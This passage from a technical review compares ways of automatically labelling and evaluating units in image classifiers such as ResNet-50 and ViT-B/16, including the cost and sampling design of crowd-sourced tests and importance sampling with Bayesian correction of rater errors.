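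Contrasting images can also improve the list of candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed a model that handles images and text both the contrasting images and the images that strongly activated a unit, and asked it what appeared only in the strongly activating set. They then generated images for each chosen label and measured the unit's average response as a percentage of its highest activation on real photographs. They reported results for 200 units from ResNet-50's last stage.

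| Method | ImageNet category names as candidates | With added labels from contrasting images |
|---|---|---|
| SemanticLens (the method they extend) | 28.2% | 34.1% |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0% | 35.2% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 38.9% |
| Contrastive Semantic Projection | 34.4% | 41.2% |

Better candidate labels helped every method by 4 to 8 points, generally more than the projection gained over CLIP-Dissect. With the added labels, the projection led CLIP-Dissect by 2.3 points on ResNet-50 and 1.4 on ResNet-101, and each average has a standard error of about 2. The evidence for a real advantage comes mainly from pooling four networks. Linear Explanations still had the highest correlation with activations on real images.

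One ResNet-50 unit shows the intended effect. SemanticLens labeled it "resort area" and Linear Explanations labeled it "palm", while the projection labeled it "thatch palm", a type of palm common at resorts. But the subtraction can remove too much. An elephant unit's contrasting images showed other animals in similar surroundings, so subtracting what they had in common also removed the animal, and the program labeled the unit "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it labeled the unit "African elephant".

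### Testing a label on new images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, treat a label as a hypothesis that an experiment can refute. Their program first selects units with a clear preference, defined as a 99th-percentile activation at least about ten times the median. It then crops each unit's 20 top images to the active region, groups the crops by visual similarity, and uses CLIP to propose two labels per group. A polysemantic unit can therefore get labels for several concepts.

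An image generator then draws pictures of each label. The activation rate is the share of these pictures that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the probing images do. For one ResNet-18 unit, the program proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The first had an activation rate of 26% and the second 98%, so the program kept only the second.

On the next-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for this method, 58% for CLIP-Dissect, 51% for Describe-and-Dissect, 46% for MILAN and 45% for Network Dissection. By definition, only 1% of the probing images pass the threshold, so even the lowest rate suggests that the labels are related to the units.

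The 86% is inflated because the program discards every label below the initial average and then averages the rest. If four labels had rates of 100%, 90%, 60% and 30%, their average would be 70%, and dropping the two below it would raise the average to 95% without improving any label. Without the verification step, the method scores 73%, which is a fairer figure to compare with CLIP-Dissect's 58%. Some of that 15-point gap may come from leaving out units with no clear preference.

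Testing a label on generated images also doesn't reveal when the label is too narrow. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs and a program labels it "poodle". Every generated poodle activates the unit, so the label passes, although it leaves out all other breeds. A person looking at the top images would notice the other breeds, but might accept "animal", which would fail the generated-image test because most animals don't activate the unit. Correlation over a whole dataset penalizes labels that are too narrow as well as labels that are too broad, which may be why it ranks the methods differently.

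LINE, the 2026 method by Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses generated images both to search for labels and to test them. It starts with ten ImageNet categories, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones. A language model takes the list with its scores and proposes a new concept. An image generator then draws five pictures of the concept, and the unit's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best concepts, and LINE chooses the highest-scoring label. For one unit, the search went from "pool table" and "dumbbell" to "weightlifting". On average, 25% of the chosen labels were not in the starting vocabulary.

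Zaigrajew and colleagues scored the labels by how often a generated image of the concept activated the unit more than an unrelated image did. On 100 ResNet-50 units, LINE scored 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best earlier method in the test and 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE had an advantage because it chose its labels using the same image generator as the test. With a different generator, LINE's scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

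The researchers also calculated correlations on real photographs, without using the generator. LINE ranked first for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but Describe-and-Dissect ranked first for the one trained on Places365. When a unit is polysemantic, LINE can keep refining one of its meanings and miss the others. LINE is also slow for large networks because it generates new images for every candidate label, which takes 88% of its computing time.

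## How many units must people examine, and what does it cost?

Running the two-choice test on every unit would cost about $25,000 for GoogLeNet and more than ten times as much for ResNet-152. Researchers therefore test a sample of units and use its average score to describe the whole network. The 2023 comparison of nine networks used 84 units per network. That is enough to detect a difference of 10 percentage points between two networks, but the score for each unit is only a rough estimate, and the sample can miss rare kinds of unit.

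### The price of one unit

For that comparison, Zimmermann and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $2.79 per session, aiming for $15 an hour. A session took about 11 minutes and contained 40 scored trials, so each scored answer cost about 7 cents. They collected 30 answers per unit, three for each of ten trials with different images. Testing one unit therefore cost $2.09 (30 × $2.79 / 40).

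Examining the roughly 7,000 units of GoogLeNet would take 210,000 answers, which would cost about $14,600 at this price. Zimmermann and colleagues put the cost at around $25,000. They don't show the calculation, but unusable answers would explain the gap. They collected 133,310 answers and kept 76,000, but they also paid the workers whose answers they rejected. They therefore paid for 1.75 answers per usable one, which raises $14,600 to about $25,700.

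The platform charged a fee as well, which Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, give as 20%. For the 75,712 convolutional units of ResNet-152, the bill would look like this:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Usable answers | 75,712 × 30 | 2,271,360 |
| Usable sessions | 2,271,360 / 40 | 56,784 |
| Pay for usable sessions | 56,784 × $2.79 | $158,000 |
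| Pay including unusable sessions | $158,000 × 1.75 | $278,000 |
| Total with a 20% fee | $278,000 × 1.2 | $333,000 |

The 2023 study cost about $12,000 including fees, or 15.8 cents per usable answer. At that rate, examining ResNet-152 would cost $359,000, similar to the estimate above.

Besides the cost, finding enough workers is an obstacle. Zimmermann and colleagues allowed each worker only one session, because people get better at the task with practice. Under that rule, and with the same rejection rate, testing ResNet-152 would require close to 100,000 different people.

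Preparing photographs takes little computing, since a graphics card needs at most about four hours to run all of ImageNet's training images through a network. Synthetic images take much longer. For most networks, 25 graphics cards needed about 12 hours to make them for 100 units, or about three hours per unit on a single card. At that rate, making them for every unit in ResNet-152 would take one card 26 years.

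*Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) estimated that human tests of all 70 million units in 835 vision models would cost more than $1 billion. That is about $14 per unit, far above the figures given so far. The estimate probably comes from dividing the earlier study's $12,000 by its 767 units, or $15.65 each. But that study tested many units under several conditions, with photographs and synthetic images or at different levels of difficulty, so it collected an average of 99 usable answers per unit. With 30 answers per unit, testing the 835 models would cost about $330 million. No research group could afford either amount, so the 2024 paper uses a program to estimate the scores.

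### Why so many answers are unusable

Zimmermann and colleagues admitted only workers from six English-speaking countries who had completed at least 2,000 approved tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%. They still rejected 43% of the answers. They excluded a session if the worker

- needed more than three attempts at the practice trials,
- spent less than 15 seconds on the instructions,
- got fewer than four of the five catch trials right (these have an obvious answer),
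- finished in under 135 seconds or took more than 2,500, or
- chose the image in the same position, upper or lower, in over 90% of trials.

No single check would be enough. A person who clicks at random has a 19% chance (6 in 32) of getting at least four of five catch trials right. The time limits detect some of these people, and the position rule detects anyone who always clicks in the same place.

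Some of the rejected workers had done nothing wrong. Of the 57,310 rejected answers, 10,570 failed only because a technical fault let people take part more than once. The other 46,740 make up 35% of all the answers collected.

Careless answers pull every score towards 50%. If a share *r* of the answers are random clicks, a unit with a true score *s* gets an average score of

(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.5*r*

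If all of that 35% had been random clicks and the researchers had kept them, a network with a true score of 85% would have scored 73%, and one with a true score of 75% would have scored 66%. The gap would have shrunk from 10 points to 6.5, which is harder to detect. The checks would also prevent a false difference between two networks if one happened to get more careless workers.

The share of usable answers depends on the platform. Douglas and colleagues ran the same psychology survey on several platforms, paying the same on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a company that recruits participants for research. Only 26% of the Mechanical Turk participants passed enough of the checks, compared with 68% on Prolific, so a usable participant cost $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $1.90 on Prolific. The criteria were strict, and nearly half of the Mechanical Turk participants failed because someone else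 in the sample had the same apparent location, which isn't proof of carelessness. In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues kept 377 of about 440 Prolific participants (86%), although their task and checks were different.

Amazon Mechanical Turk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its notice *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). The dollar figures above are therefore what the test used to cost, and a new study would have to recruit elsewhere.

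A newer problem is that participants can let an AI agent do the work. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that attention checks were designed to catch human error, whereas language models can follow complicated instructions. An agent that can see images would probably also pass the catch trials in a two-choice test, and its answers would be counted as evidence of human understanding.

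The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged about 16% of 400 Mechanical Turk responses as possibly non-human, but fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 other companies. Prolific paid for that study and has not released its detection tool to outside researchers. The flagged responses were so poor that the study's lead author thinks they came from old-fashioned scripts. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, are more worried. They discuss *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) and conclude that paid participants are already sending agents to answer for them.

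### Which units go into the sample?

Zimmermann and colleagues chose each unit by drawing a layer at random and then drawing a unit from that layer. Later layers usually have more units, so giving every unit in the network the same chance would mostly pick units from late layers.

The two methods estimate different averages. Suppose a network has only two layers:

| | Units | Average score | Chance of a given unit per draw, layer first | Chance of a given unit per draw, uniform |
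|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 64 | 90% | 1 in 128 | 1 in 576 |
| Late layer | 512 | 75% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 576 |

Drawing the layer first gives each layer half the weight, so the expected average is (90 + 75) / 2 = 82.5%. Drawing units uniformly gives the 512-unit late layer eight times the weight of the 64-unit early layer, so the expected average is (64 × 90 + 512 × 75) / 576 = 76.7%. Someone who wants to know how well people understand a typical unit needs the second average, because the first describes a typical layer.

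Sampling all layers equally can overrepresent units from narrow layers. Nearly half of DenseNet-201's convolutional layers are 3 × 3 convolutions with only 32 channels each. These layers would receive nearly half of the draws from convolutional layers but contain only 18% of the convolutional units.

A researcher who samples layers first and then units within them can recover the average over all units by weighting each layer's mean by its number of units, but only with enough tested units in every layer. ResNet-50 has about 120 eligible layers, counting convolutions, normalizations and block outputs, so 84 draws would leave about half of the layers with no tested units.

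The rules for sampling units also differed between networks. For GoogLeNet, Zimmermann and colleagues sampled only from the last layers of each Inception module, as earlier studies had done, and for vision transformers they sampled from only one type of layer. A difference between two networks' averages can therefore come partly from the types of layer sampled.

### Why 84 units?

Zimmermann and colleagues chose the sample size with a power analysis, which calculates how many measurements a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. In a pilot, they and other members of their laboratory took the test on GoogLeNet and on a ResNet-50 trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to images. The networks' average scores differed by 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.15. They decided that a difference of at least 0.10 would matter in practice.

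The required sample depends on the ratio of these two numbers, *d* = 0.10 / 0.15 = 0.67. They accepted a 1% risk of declaring a difference where none exists and wanted a 95% chance of detecting a real one. A standard approximation for the number of units per network is

*n* ≈ 2(2.58 + 1.64)² / *d*² ≈ 80

where 2.58 and 1.64 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to the 1% and the 95%. Their statistical test compares ranks instead of averages and needs about 5% more units, or 84. The software they used put the minimum at 86.

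With 30 answers per unit and 40 per worker, 86 units would take 64.5 workers. They settled for 84 units, which takes exactly 63.

The calculation allowed for up to five comparisons, but nine networks form 36 pairs, and testing them all requires a stricter standard for each. At the strictest level, the chance of detecting a 10-point difference falls from 95% to roughly 85%.

Smaller differences are much easier to miss. Even at the original 1% significance level, the study would detect a real difference of 5 points only about a third of the time. Detecting it as reliably as a 10-point difference would take four times as many units. So if the study finds no significant difference between two networks, their averages are probably less than 10 points apart, but they may not be equal.

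### How accurate are the scores?

A unit's score comes from 30 right-or-wrong answers. If its true score is 80%, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 30) = 0.073

so the measured score will usually fall between 66% and 94%. Two units that score 70% and 85% could easily be equally clear. The real error may be somewhat larger because three people answer each trial, and a trial with confusing images will mislead all three.

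The network's average is more accurate because errors in individual units partly cancel out. Its standard error is

√((σ² + *v*/*m*) / *n*)

Here *n* is the number of units, *m* is the number of answers per unit, and σ is the spread of true scores between units, estimated at 0.15 from the pilot. *v* is the variance of a single answer around its unit's true score, about 0.14 if scores average 80%. With 84 units and 30 answers each, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points in each direction. For a difference between two such networks, the interval extends about 5 points in each direction. The 3-point gap between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 is well within that range.

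A sample can give an accurate average and still miss important units. Suppose that 1% of a network's units respond to human faces and that every unit is equally likely to be drawn. The chance that a sample of 84 contains none of them is 0.99⁸⁴, or 43%. A researcher would need to sample about 300 units to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If none of the 84 units responds to faces, the researcher can be 95% confident only that such units make up less than 3.5% of the network, which could still be 2,650 units in ResNet-152.

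Rare units also matter when comparing networks. In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues used their program's scores to show that networks differ mainly in their least interpretable units, while the most interpretable units score about equally well across networks. A sample of 84 units contains only about four from the bottom 5%.

### More units or more answers per unit?

The formula for the standard error also shows how to spend a fixed budget. The study bought 2,520 usable answers per network for each set of 84 units. Spreading the same number over more units would have reduced the error of the average:

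| Units | Answers per unit | Standard error of the network's average |
|---|---|---|
| 84 | 30 | 1.8 points |
| 252 | 10 | 1.2 points |
| 840 | 3 | 0.9 points |
| 2,520 | 1 | 0.8 points |

More answers per unit reduce only *v*/*m*, the noise within units, whereas more units also reduce the error from the differences between them. Most of the gain comes by the time each unit has three answers. But individual scores become almost meaningless, so this design doesn't suit a researcher who wants to find the clearest units or check a program's score for each one.

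Colin and colleagues tested this trade-off in a pilot with 80 units of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They used the average from all the data, 0.5555, as the reference. For each design, they then drew 200 smaller random sets of the data and measured how much the average varied.

| Data kept | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|
| 10 units, all their answers | 0.0291 |
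| 30 units, all their answers | 0.0142 |
| 60 units, all their answers | 0.0057 |
| 80 units, 1 image, 1 answer | 0.0376 |
| 80 units, 1 image, 3 answers | 0.0278 |
| 80 units, 10 images, 1 answer per image | 0.0083 |

They conclude that the number of units matters more than repetition, and point out that 30 units with ten images each give a steadier average than 80 units with three answers each on a single image. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 80 units have 240 answers in total, while the 30 units have at least 300 and probably more.

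The standard deviation for 60 units is also misleadingly low. Those units came from a pool of only 80, so any two samples share most of their units and have similar averages. The figures for 10 and 30 units suggest a standard deviation between individual units of about 0.098. For 60 units drawn from a network with thousands, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.098 / √60 = 0.013, more than twice the value in the table.

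The last row provides better evidence for their conclusion. The pilot's description is unclear about whether the full data include three answers per image. If they do, 30 units with all their answers amount to 900 answers, and 80 units with one answer per image amount to 800. The second design then uses slightly fewer answers and has a smaller error (0.0083 against 0.0142). This agrees with the formula, although the pilot covers only one network.

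### Choosing features the classifier relies on

For their main study, Colin and colleagues tested about 5,900 sparse-autoencoder features from six vision transformers. They grouped ImageNet's 1,000 categories into 559 broader classes and picked one image at random from each. For every image, they selected the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, measuring each feature's contribution as its activation multiplied by the rate at which the prediction changes with it. They left out features active on more than 10% of image patches.

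This produced 559 × 3 = 1,677 trials per network. The same feature can be among the top three for several images, so the number of distinct features ranged from 545 for CLIP to 1,305 for the larger of two transformers trained on labelled images. Most features received only one or two answers in the task where participants clicked on the feature's location.

Paying all of the roughly 440 participants $2.95 each comes to about $1,300 before fees, or 22 cents per feature. The 2023 study cost $15.65 per unit, but it used a different task and collected far more answers for each unit. *Beyond Top Activations*, which checks written labels, reports that choosing images better cut labelling costs about 30-fold.

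Selecting features by their relevance to predictions for the same 559 images means that all six networks are compared on features that have similar roles. It also focuses the effort on features that affect decisions, as the mammogram study did by choosing influential units. But the average then describes the features a classifier relies on most for ordinary images. Features that rarely matter, or matter only for unusual images, are unlikely to be tested, and people may find them easier or harder to understand than the ones in the sample.

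## Which images should raters see, and how are their errors corrected?

Researchers usually check a written label by showing raters the images that activate the unit most and asking whether the label fits them. This check can't detect labels that are too general. Suppose a probing dataset of 50,000 images contains 5,000 dogs, 50 of them dalmatians, and a unit responds only to the dalmatians. All of its top images show dogs, so raters will accept the label "dog", although the unit doesn't respond to 99% of the dogs. To catch the mistake, raters would also need to see images that activate the unit weakly or not at all.

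Showing raters more of the dataset creates two new problems. Most images are unrelated to the label, so raters spend nearly all their time answering "no". And if a concept is rare, even occasional mistakes produce more false positives than true positives.

### Measures that miss a wrong label

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat a label as a prediction that the unit will be active on images that show the concept and inactive on the rest. Their simplest example is a unit that responds to pets, tested on six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The table gives the precision, hit rate and IoU of four possible labels. Precision is computed here over all images that activate the unit, and IoU over sets of images instead of sets of pixels.

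| Label | Precision | Hit rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Only IoU picks out "pet" as the right label, because precision can't distinguish it from "animal" and hit rate can't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat". (Oikarinen and colleagues call precision "recall" and hit rate "precision", because they judge the label's predictions instead of the unit's.) A test on top-activating images alone measures only precision.

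To see which measures can detect such errors in general, Oikarinen and colleagues took units with a known or well-matched concept and damaged the concept's labels in two ways. The missing-labels test deletes a random half of the labels, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra-labels test adds labels to random images until the number of labels doubles, which imitates a description that is too general. A useful measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. A measure passed a test if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units. The table shows average results on real units from vision and language models for some of the 18 measures.

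| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Five measures passed: correlation, IoU, the F1-score (which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU), cosine similarity, and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

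Most of the others fail because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit responds to exactly 50 of 50,000 images, and a label fits those 50 perfectly. Adding 50 wrong images to the label lowers its accuracy, the share of all images on which label and unit agree, only from 100% to 99.9%. Accuracy barely changes because it counts the 49,900 images that neither activate the unit nor show the concept. IoU excludes those images, so it falls from 1 to 0.5.

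AUC is the probability that an image that activates the unit gets a higher score for the concept than one that doesn't. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the two-choice test as an approximation of AUC. The comparison is loose, since the test involves no written label, but a concept that is too broad can score well on both. For example, a participant who thinks the dalmatian unit responds to animals will correctly choose a dalmatian over a bowl of soup.

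Tests on generated images have the opposite bias, favouring labels that are too specific, such as "poodle" for a unit that responds to all dogs.

### Correlation between activation and concept

The measure that did best overall uses the full range of activations. Let *a*ᵢ be the unit's activation on image *i*, and let *c*ᵢ be 1 if the image shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, or a probability in between. With μ for the mean of each quantity, σ for its standard deviation and *n* for the number of images, the correlation is

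ρ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*a*ᵢ − μₐ)(*c*ᵢ − μ_c) / (σₐσ_c)

An image raises the correlation if activation and concept are both above average or both below average. The correlation is 1 if the concept predicts the activation perfectly and 0 if there is no linear relation between them. If the dalmatian unit has the same activation on all 50 dalmatians and zero on everything else, the correlation is 1 for the label "dalmatian" and 0.09 for the label "dog".

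Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on units whose correct concept they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer. They scored every pair of unit and candidate label and checked whether the correct pairs scored highest. On a scale where 1 means that every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect one and random guessing gives about 0, correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81 and precision 0.67. Cosine similarity was close behind correlation at 0.87, but it is sensitive to a unit's average activation.

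Passing these tests is a minimum requirement. The labels were damaged at random, whereas a real label that is too general adds related images, such as other breeds of dog. But when the researchers repeated the extra-labels test with real superclasses, the results were almost the same.

### Why not simply ask about every image?

Correlation depends on the whole dataset, so someone has to determine whether the concept is present in images of all kinds. *Beyond Top Activations*, the crowd study that does this, has a simple task: a worker sees a label and 15 images and selects the images that show the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* gives the price as 5 cents for the worker and 1 cent for Amazon Mechanical Turk, or 0.4 cents per judgement. Three judgements for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would cost

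50,000 × 3 × $0.004 = $600

for one label of one unit. Testing a thousand labels this way would cost $600,000.

A random sample is cheaper but usually useless for a rare concept. Each ImageNet category makes up one in 1,000 of the validation images, so a random sample of 180 has an 84% chance of containing no example of a given category, in which case no correlation can be computed.

A common shortcut in work on language models is to use half top-activating inputs and half random ones. With images, this brings back the original bias, because the top images count for far more than their share of the dataset. In the extra-labels test, the share of units for which correlation detected the damage fell from 99.9% to 60.3% with this kind of sample.

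### Importance sampling

Importance sampling also shows the informative images more often, but then it corrects for having done so. Write *h*(*x*) for the amount that image *x* contributes to the correlation, which is its standardized activation multiplied by its standardized concept value. The correlation is the average of *h* over the dataset. If *p*(*x*) is an image's chance of being drawn at random and *q*(*x*) its chance under the new scheme, the estimate from *m* sampled images is

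ρ ≈ (1/*m*) Σⱼ *h*(*x*ⱼ) · *p*(*x*ⱼ) / *q*(*x*ⱼ)

An image that the program draws 50 times as often as normal counts only one fiftieth as much.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 images, ten of which contribute 80 each while the rest contribute nothing. The true average is 0.8. A random sample of 20 images contains none of the ten 82% of the time and gives an estimate of 0. If it contains one, the estimate is 80 / 20 = 4. Now suppose the program makes half of its draws from the ten important images. Each has a 5% chance per draw instead of 0.1%, so its contribution is divided by 50, from 80 to 1.6. About ten of the 20 draws will be important images, so the estimates cluster around 10 × 1.6 / 20 = 0.8, the true average.

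The best possible scheme draws each image in proportion to the size of its contribution, |*h*(*x*)|. But this requires knowing which images show the concept, which is what the raters are supposed to determine. *Beyond Top Activations* uses a guess from SigLIP, the CLIP-like model that also helps to write Linear Explanations, and mixes it with random sampling:

*q*(*x*) = 0.8 · *q*_SigLIP(*x*) + 0.2 · *p*(*x*)

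The random part of the sample protects against SigLIP's errors. Even an image that SigLIP scores as irrelevant is selected a fifth as often as it would be in a random sample, so raters can still find a concept that SigLIP missed. This also limits each image's weight to five times what it would be in a random sample.

The method needs about 13 times fewer images than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. An earlier version of the same study, titled *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, reported about 30 times fewer.

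The average hides large differences between concepts. *Beyond Top Activations* groups units by how well SigLIP can recognize their concept, measured by an AUC where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and gives the relative error of the estimated correlation with 180 images:

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Units | Error with random sampling | Error with importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
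| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

For the half of units whose concept SigLIP recognizes almost perfectly, importance sampling reduces the error by a factor of more than seven. It is no better than random sampling for the tenth of units whose concept SigLIP can barely recognize, even though human judgement would be most valuable for those concepts because a program can't replace it there.

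The choice of model matters less. Using the older CLIP instead of SigLIP raises the error by about 5%, and using the newer SigLIP 2 lowers it by about 2%. Sampling images in proportion to the square of the unit's standardized activation, which requires none of these models, does much better than random sampling but not as well as using SigLIP.

### What a 23% error rate does to a rare concept

Raters on Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23% of the time, judging by a trial on images with known ImageNet categories. Suppose that they make this error equally often on all images, and that a concept is present in 50 of 50,000. If every image gets the same number of ratings, the result looks like this:

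| Rule for accepting the concept | Correct detections | False detections | Correlation for a perfect label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater says yes | 39 | 11,500 | 0.04 |
| At least two of three say yes | 43 | 6,700 | 0.07 |
| All three say yes | 23 | 610 | 0.13 |

The last column assumes that the unit responds to exactly the 50 images with the concept, so the correlation should be 1. With a majority vote of three raters, it comes out as 0.07. Requiring all three to agree removes most of the false detections but also nearly half of the true ones.

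A better rule takes into account how likely the concept was before anyone rated the image. Bayes' theorem combines this prior probability, *P*, with the ratings. If the error rate is η, and *y* raters say yes and *z* say no, the probability that the concept is present is

*c* = *P*(1 − η)ʸηᶻ / [*P*(1 − η)ʸηᶻ + (1 − *P*)ηʸ(1 − η)ᶻ]

The numerator is the probability that the concept is present and produces these ratings. The second term in the denominator is the probability that it is absent and the same ratings come from mistakes. With η = 0.23 and a prior of 1%, two yes votes give

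*c* = 0.01 × 0.77² / (0.01 × 0.77² + 0.99 × 0.23²) = 0.10

so even when two raters agree, there is a 90% chance that both are wrong. The result with three raters depends heavily on the prior:

| Votes for yes | Prior of 1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 1 of 3 | 0.3% | 1.5% | 23% |
| 2 of 3 | 3.3% | 15% | 77% |
| 3 of 3 | 27% | 66% | 97% |

A majority vote would turn the last two rows into a plain "yes". The Bayesian method uses the probability itself in the correlation, so a doubtful image has little effect on the result.

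One version of the method gives every image a 5% prior probability of containing the concept. The other uses SigLIP's estimate for each image as the prior, so two yes votes result in a higher probability when SigLIP's estimate is higher. The second version needs about a third as many ratings per image as simpler methods, and together with importance sampling it lowers the total cost about 40-fold.

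The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely for every image. In practice, a worker is more likely to mistake a pointer for a dalmatian than to mistake a bowl of soup for one, and three workers who don't know what a ground beetle looks like may all choose the same wrong insect. The researchers tried a model in which the error rate varies between images around an average of 23%. It did slightly worse than the simple one, perhaps because even nine ratings are too few to estimate a single image's error rate.

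### Five labelling methods compared

The study applied both techniques to 100 random units in the last stage of ResNet-50 and 100 in a late layer of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. Each unit had labels from five programs, which made 1,000 combinations of unit and label. For each combination, three raters judged each of 180 images. This cost $2.16 per combination, or $2,160 for the study. *Beyond Top Activations* estimates that random sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000 for the same accuracy.

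The five programs did best in an earlier automatic comparison. They are Linear Explanations (limited here to one concept per unit), CLIP-Dissect, Describe-and-Dissect, the agent MAIA, and INVERT (2023), which searches for the concept whose images a unit's activation best separates from all other images. The table gives the average correlations from *Beyond Top Activations*. "With SigLIP" means that SigLIP supplied the prior for each image, and "ratings only" means that every image had a prior of 5%.

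| Method | ResNet-50, with SigLIP | ResNet-50, ratings only | ViT-B/16, with SigLIP | ViT-B/16, ratings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.180 | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.102 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.136 | 0.102 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| INVERT | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.117 | 0.064 |
| MAIA | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.056 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.090 | 0.069 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column. The researchers think this is because it was the only one of the five designed to describe the whole range of activations. The order of the other four changes from column to column.

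The size of Linear Explanations' lead depends on SigLIP. With SigLIP's estimates as the prior, Linear Explanations were significantly better than every other method on both networks. With ratings only, their lead over CLIP-Dissect could be due to chance (*p* = 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on ViT-B/16). This matters because the study also uses SigLIP to choose the images, and a larger model from the same family to choose the concepts for Linear Explanations. If both models detect a concept where there is none, the label and its evaluation will share the error, and the wrong label will score well.

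There are two reasons to believe the ranking anyway. In the trial with known categories, using SigLIP's estimates as the prior brought the correlations closer to their true values, so the "with SigLIP" columns are probably more accurate on average. The labels from Linear Explanations were also more useful in a test without raters. For each category in another dataset, such as CIFAR-10, the researchers picked the ResNet-50 unit whose label was closest in meaning to the category's name and measured how well it recognized that category. The AUC was 0.787 with labels from Linear Explanations, 0.763 with CLIP-Dissect, 0.751 with INVERT and 0.697 with Describe-and-Dissect. On Places365, however, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were nearly tied (0.727 and 0.726).

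The two methods that rely on language models, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, did no better than the simpler ones. They concentrate on top-activating images, which makes their labels too specific, and the quality of their labels varies more from unit to unit. MAIA produced the best label for some units but labeled others "Undetermined Selectivity", and on its first run it returned no description for about 10 of the 100 ResNet-50 units and 20 of the 100 ViT-B/16 units. The study ran MAIA with GPT-4o and Describe-and-Dissect with Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024, so its results are weak evidence of what an agent could do with a current model.

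### Why are the correlations so low?

Averaged over both networks, the best method reached a correlation of about 0.21, so its labels account for 4% to 5% of the variation in activation. For comparison, "dog" had a correlation of 0.09 with the imaginary dalmatian unit.

The correlations are low partly because each label contains only one concept. When *Beyond Top Activations* allowed Linear Explanations to use several, their correlation in the automatic comparison rose from 0.24 to 0.38 on ResNet-50 and from 0.30 to 0.35 on ViT-B/16. A yes-or-no concept also can't reproduce an activation that varies by degrees. The units also differ. One ResNet-50 unit responds to both trains and invertebrates, and the study found no unit in that network with a very high correlation. In ViT-B/16 it found several above 0.5, including one that seems to respond only to Alpine ibexes and other mountain goats.

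Noise in the ratings also lowers the scores. Fleiss's kappa measures agreement among raters, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.27 for labels of ResNet-50 units and 0.19 for ViT-B/16. Poor labels explain some of the low agreement, since raters can't consistently judge whether an image shows "Undetermined Selectivity". But even in the trial with known categories, where the concepts were clear, crowd workers reached only 0.40, while three of the researchers reached 0.77. More careful raters would have produced a much clearer result.

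With ratings this noisy, a program can be as accurate as people. In the same trial, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human ratings per label without its help, or 100 ratings combined with its estimates. The study collected 540 per label. On these figures, its human ratings alone would have been less accurate than SigLIP, so they were useful mainly in combination with it. Above about 1,000 ratings, human ratings were most accurate without SigLIP's estimates as a prior. However, the trial covered only ten ResNet-50 units, and its concepts were ImageNet categories, which SigLIP recognizes well. For textures or unusual shapes, people may need far fewer ratings to outperform SigLIP.

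The ranking may not hold for other kinds of unit, because the study covers only one late layer in each of two networks trained on ImageNet. Network Dissection did not qualify for the human comparison, but it might do better on early layers, or on networks trained on Places365, because its Broden labels fit that dataset's content better. Non-expert raters also favour simple labels because they can't confirm ones that require specialist knowledge, so a correct label for a unit in a mammogram classifier would probably score badly.

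### Does the label survive a change of images?

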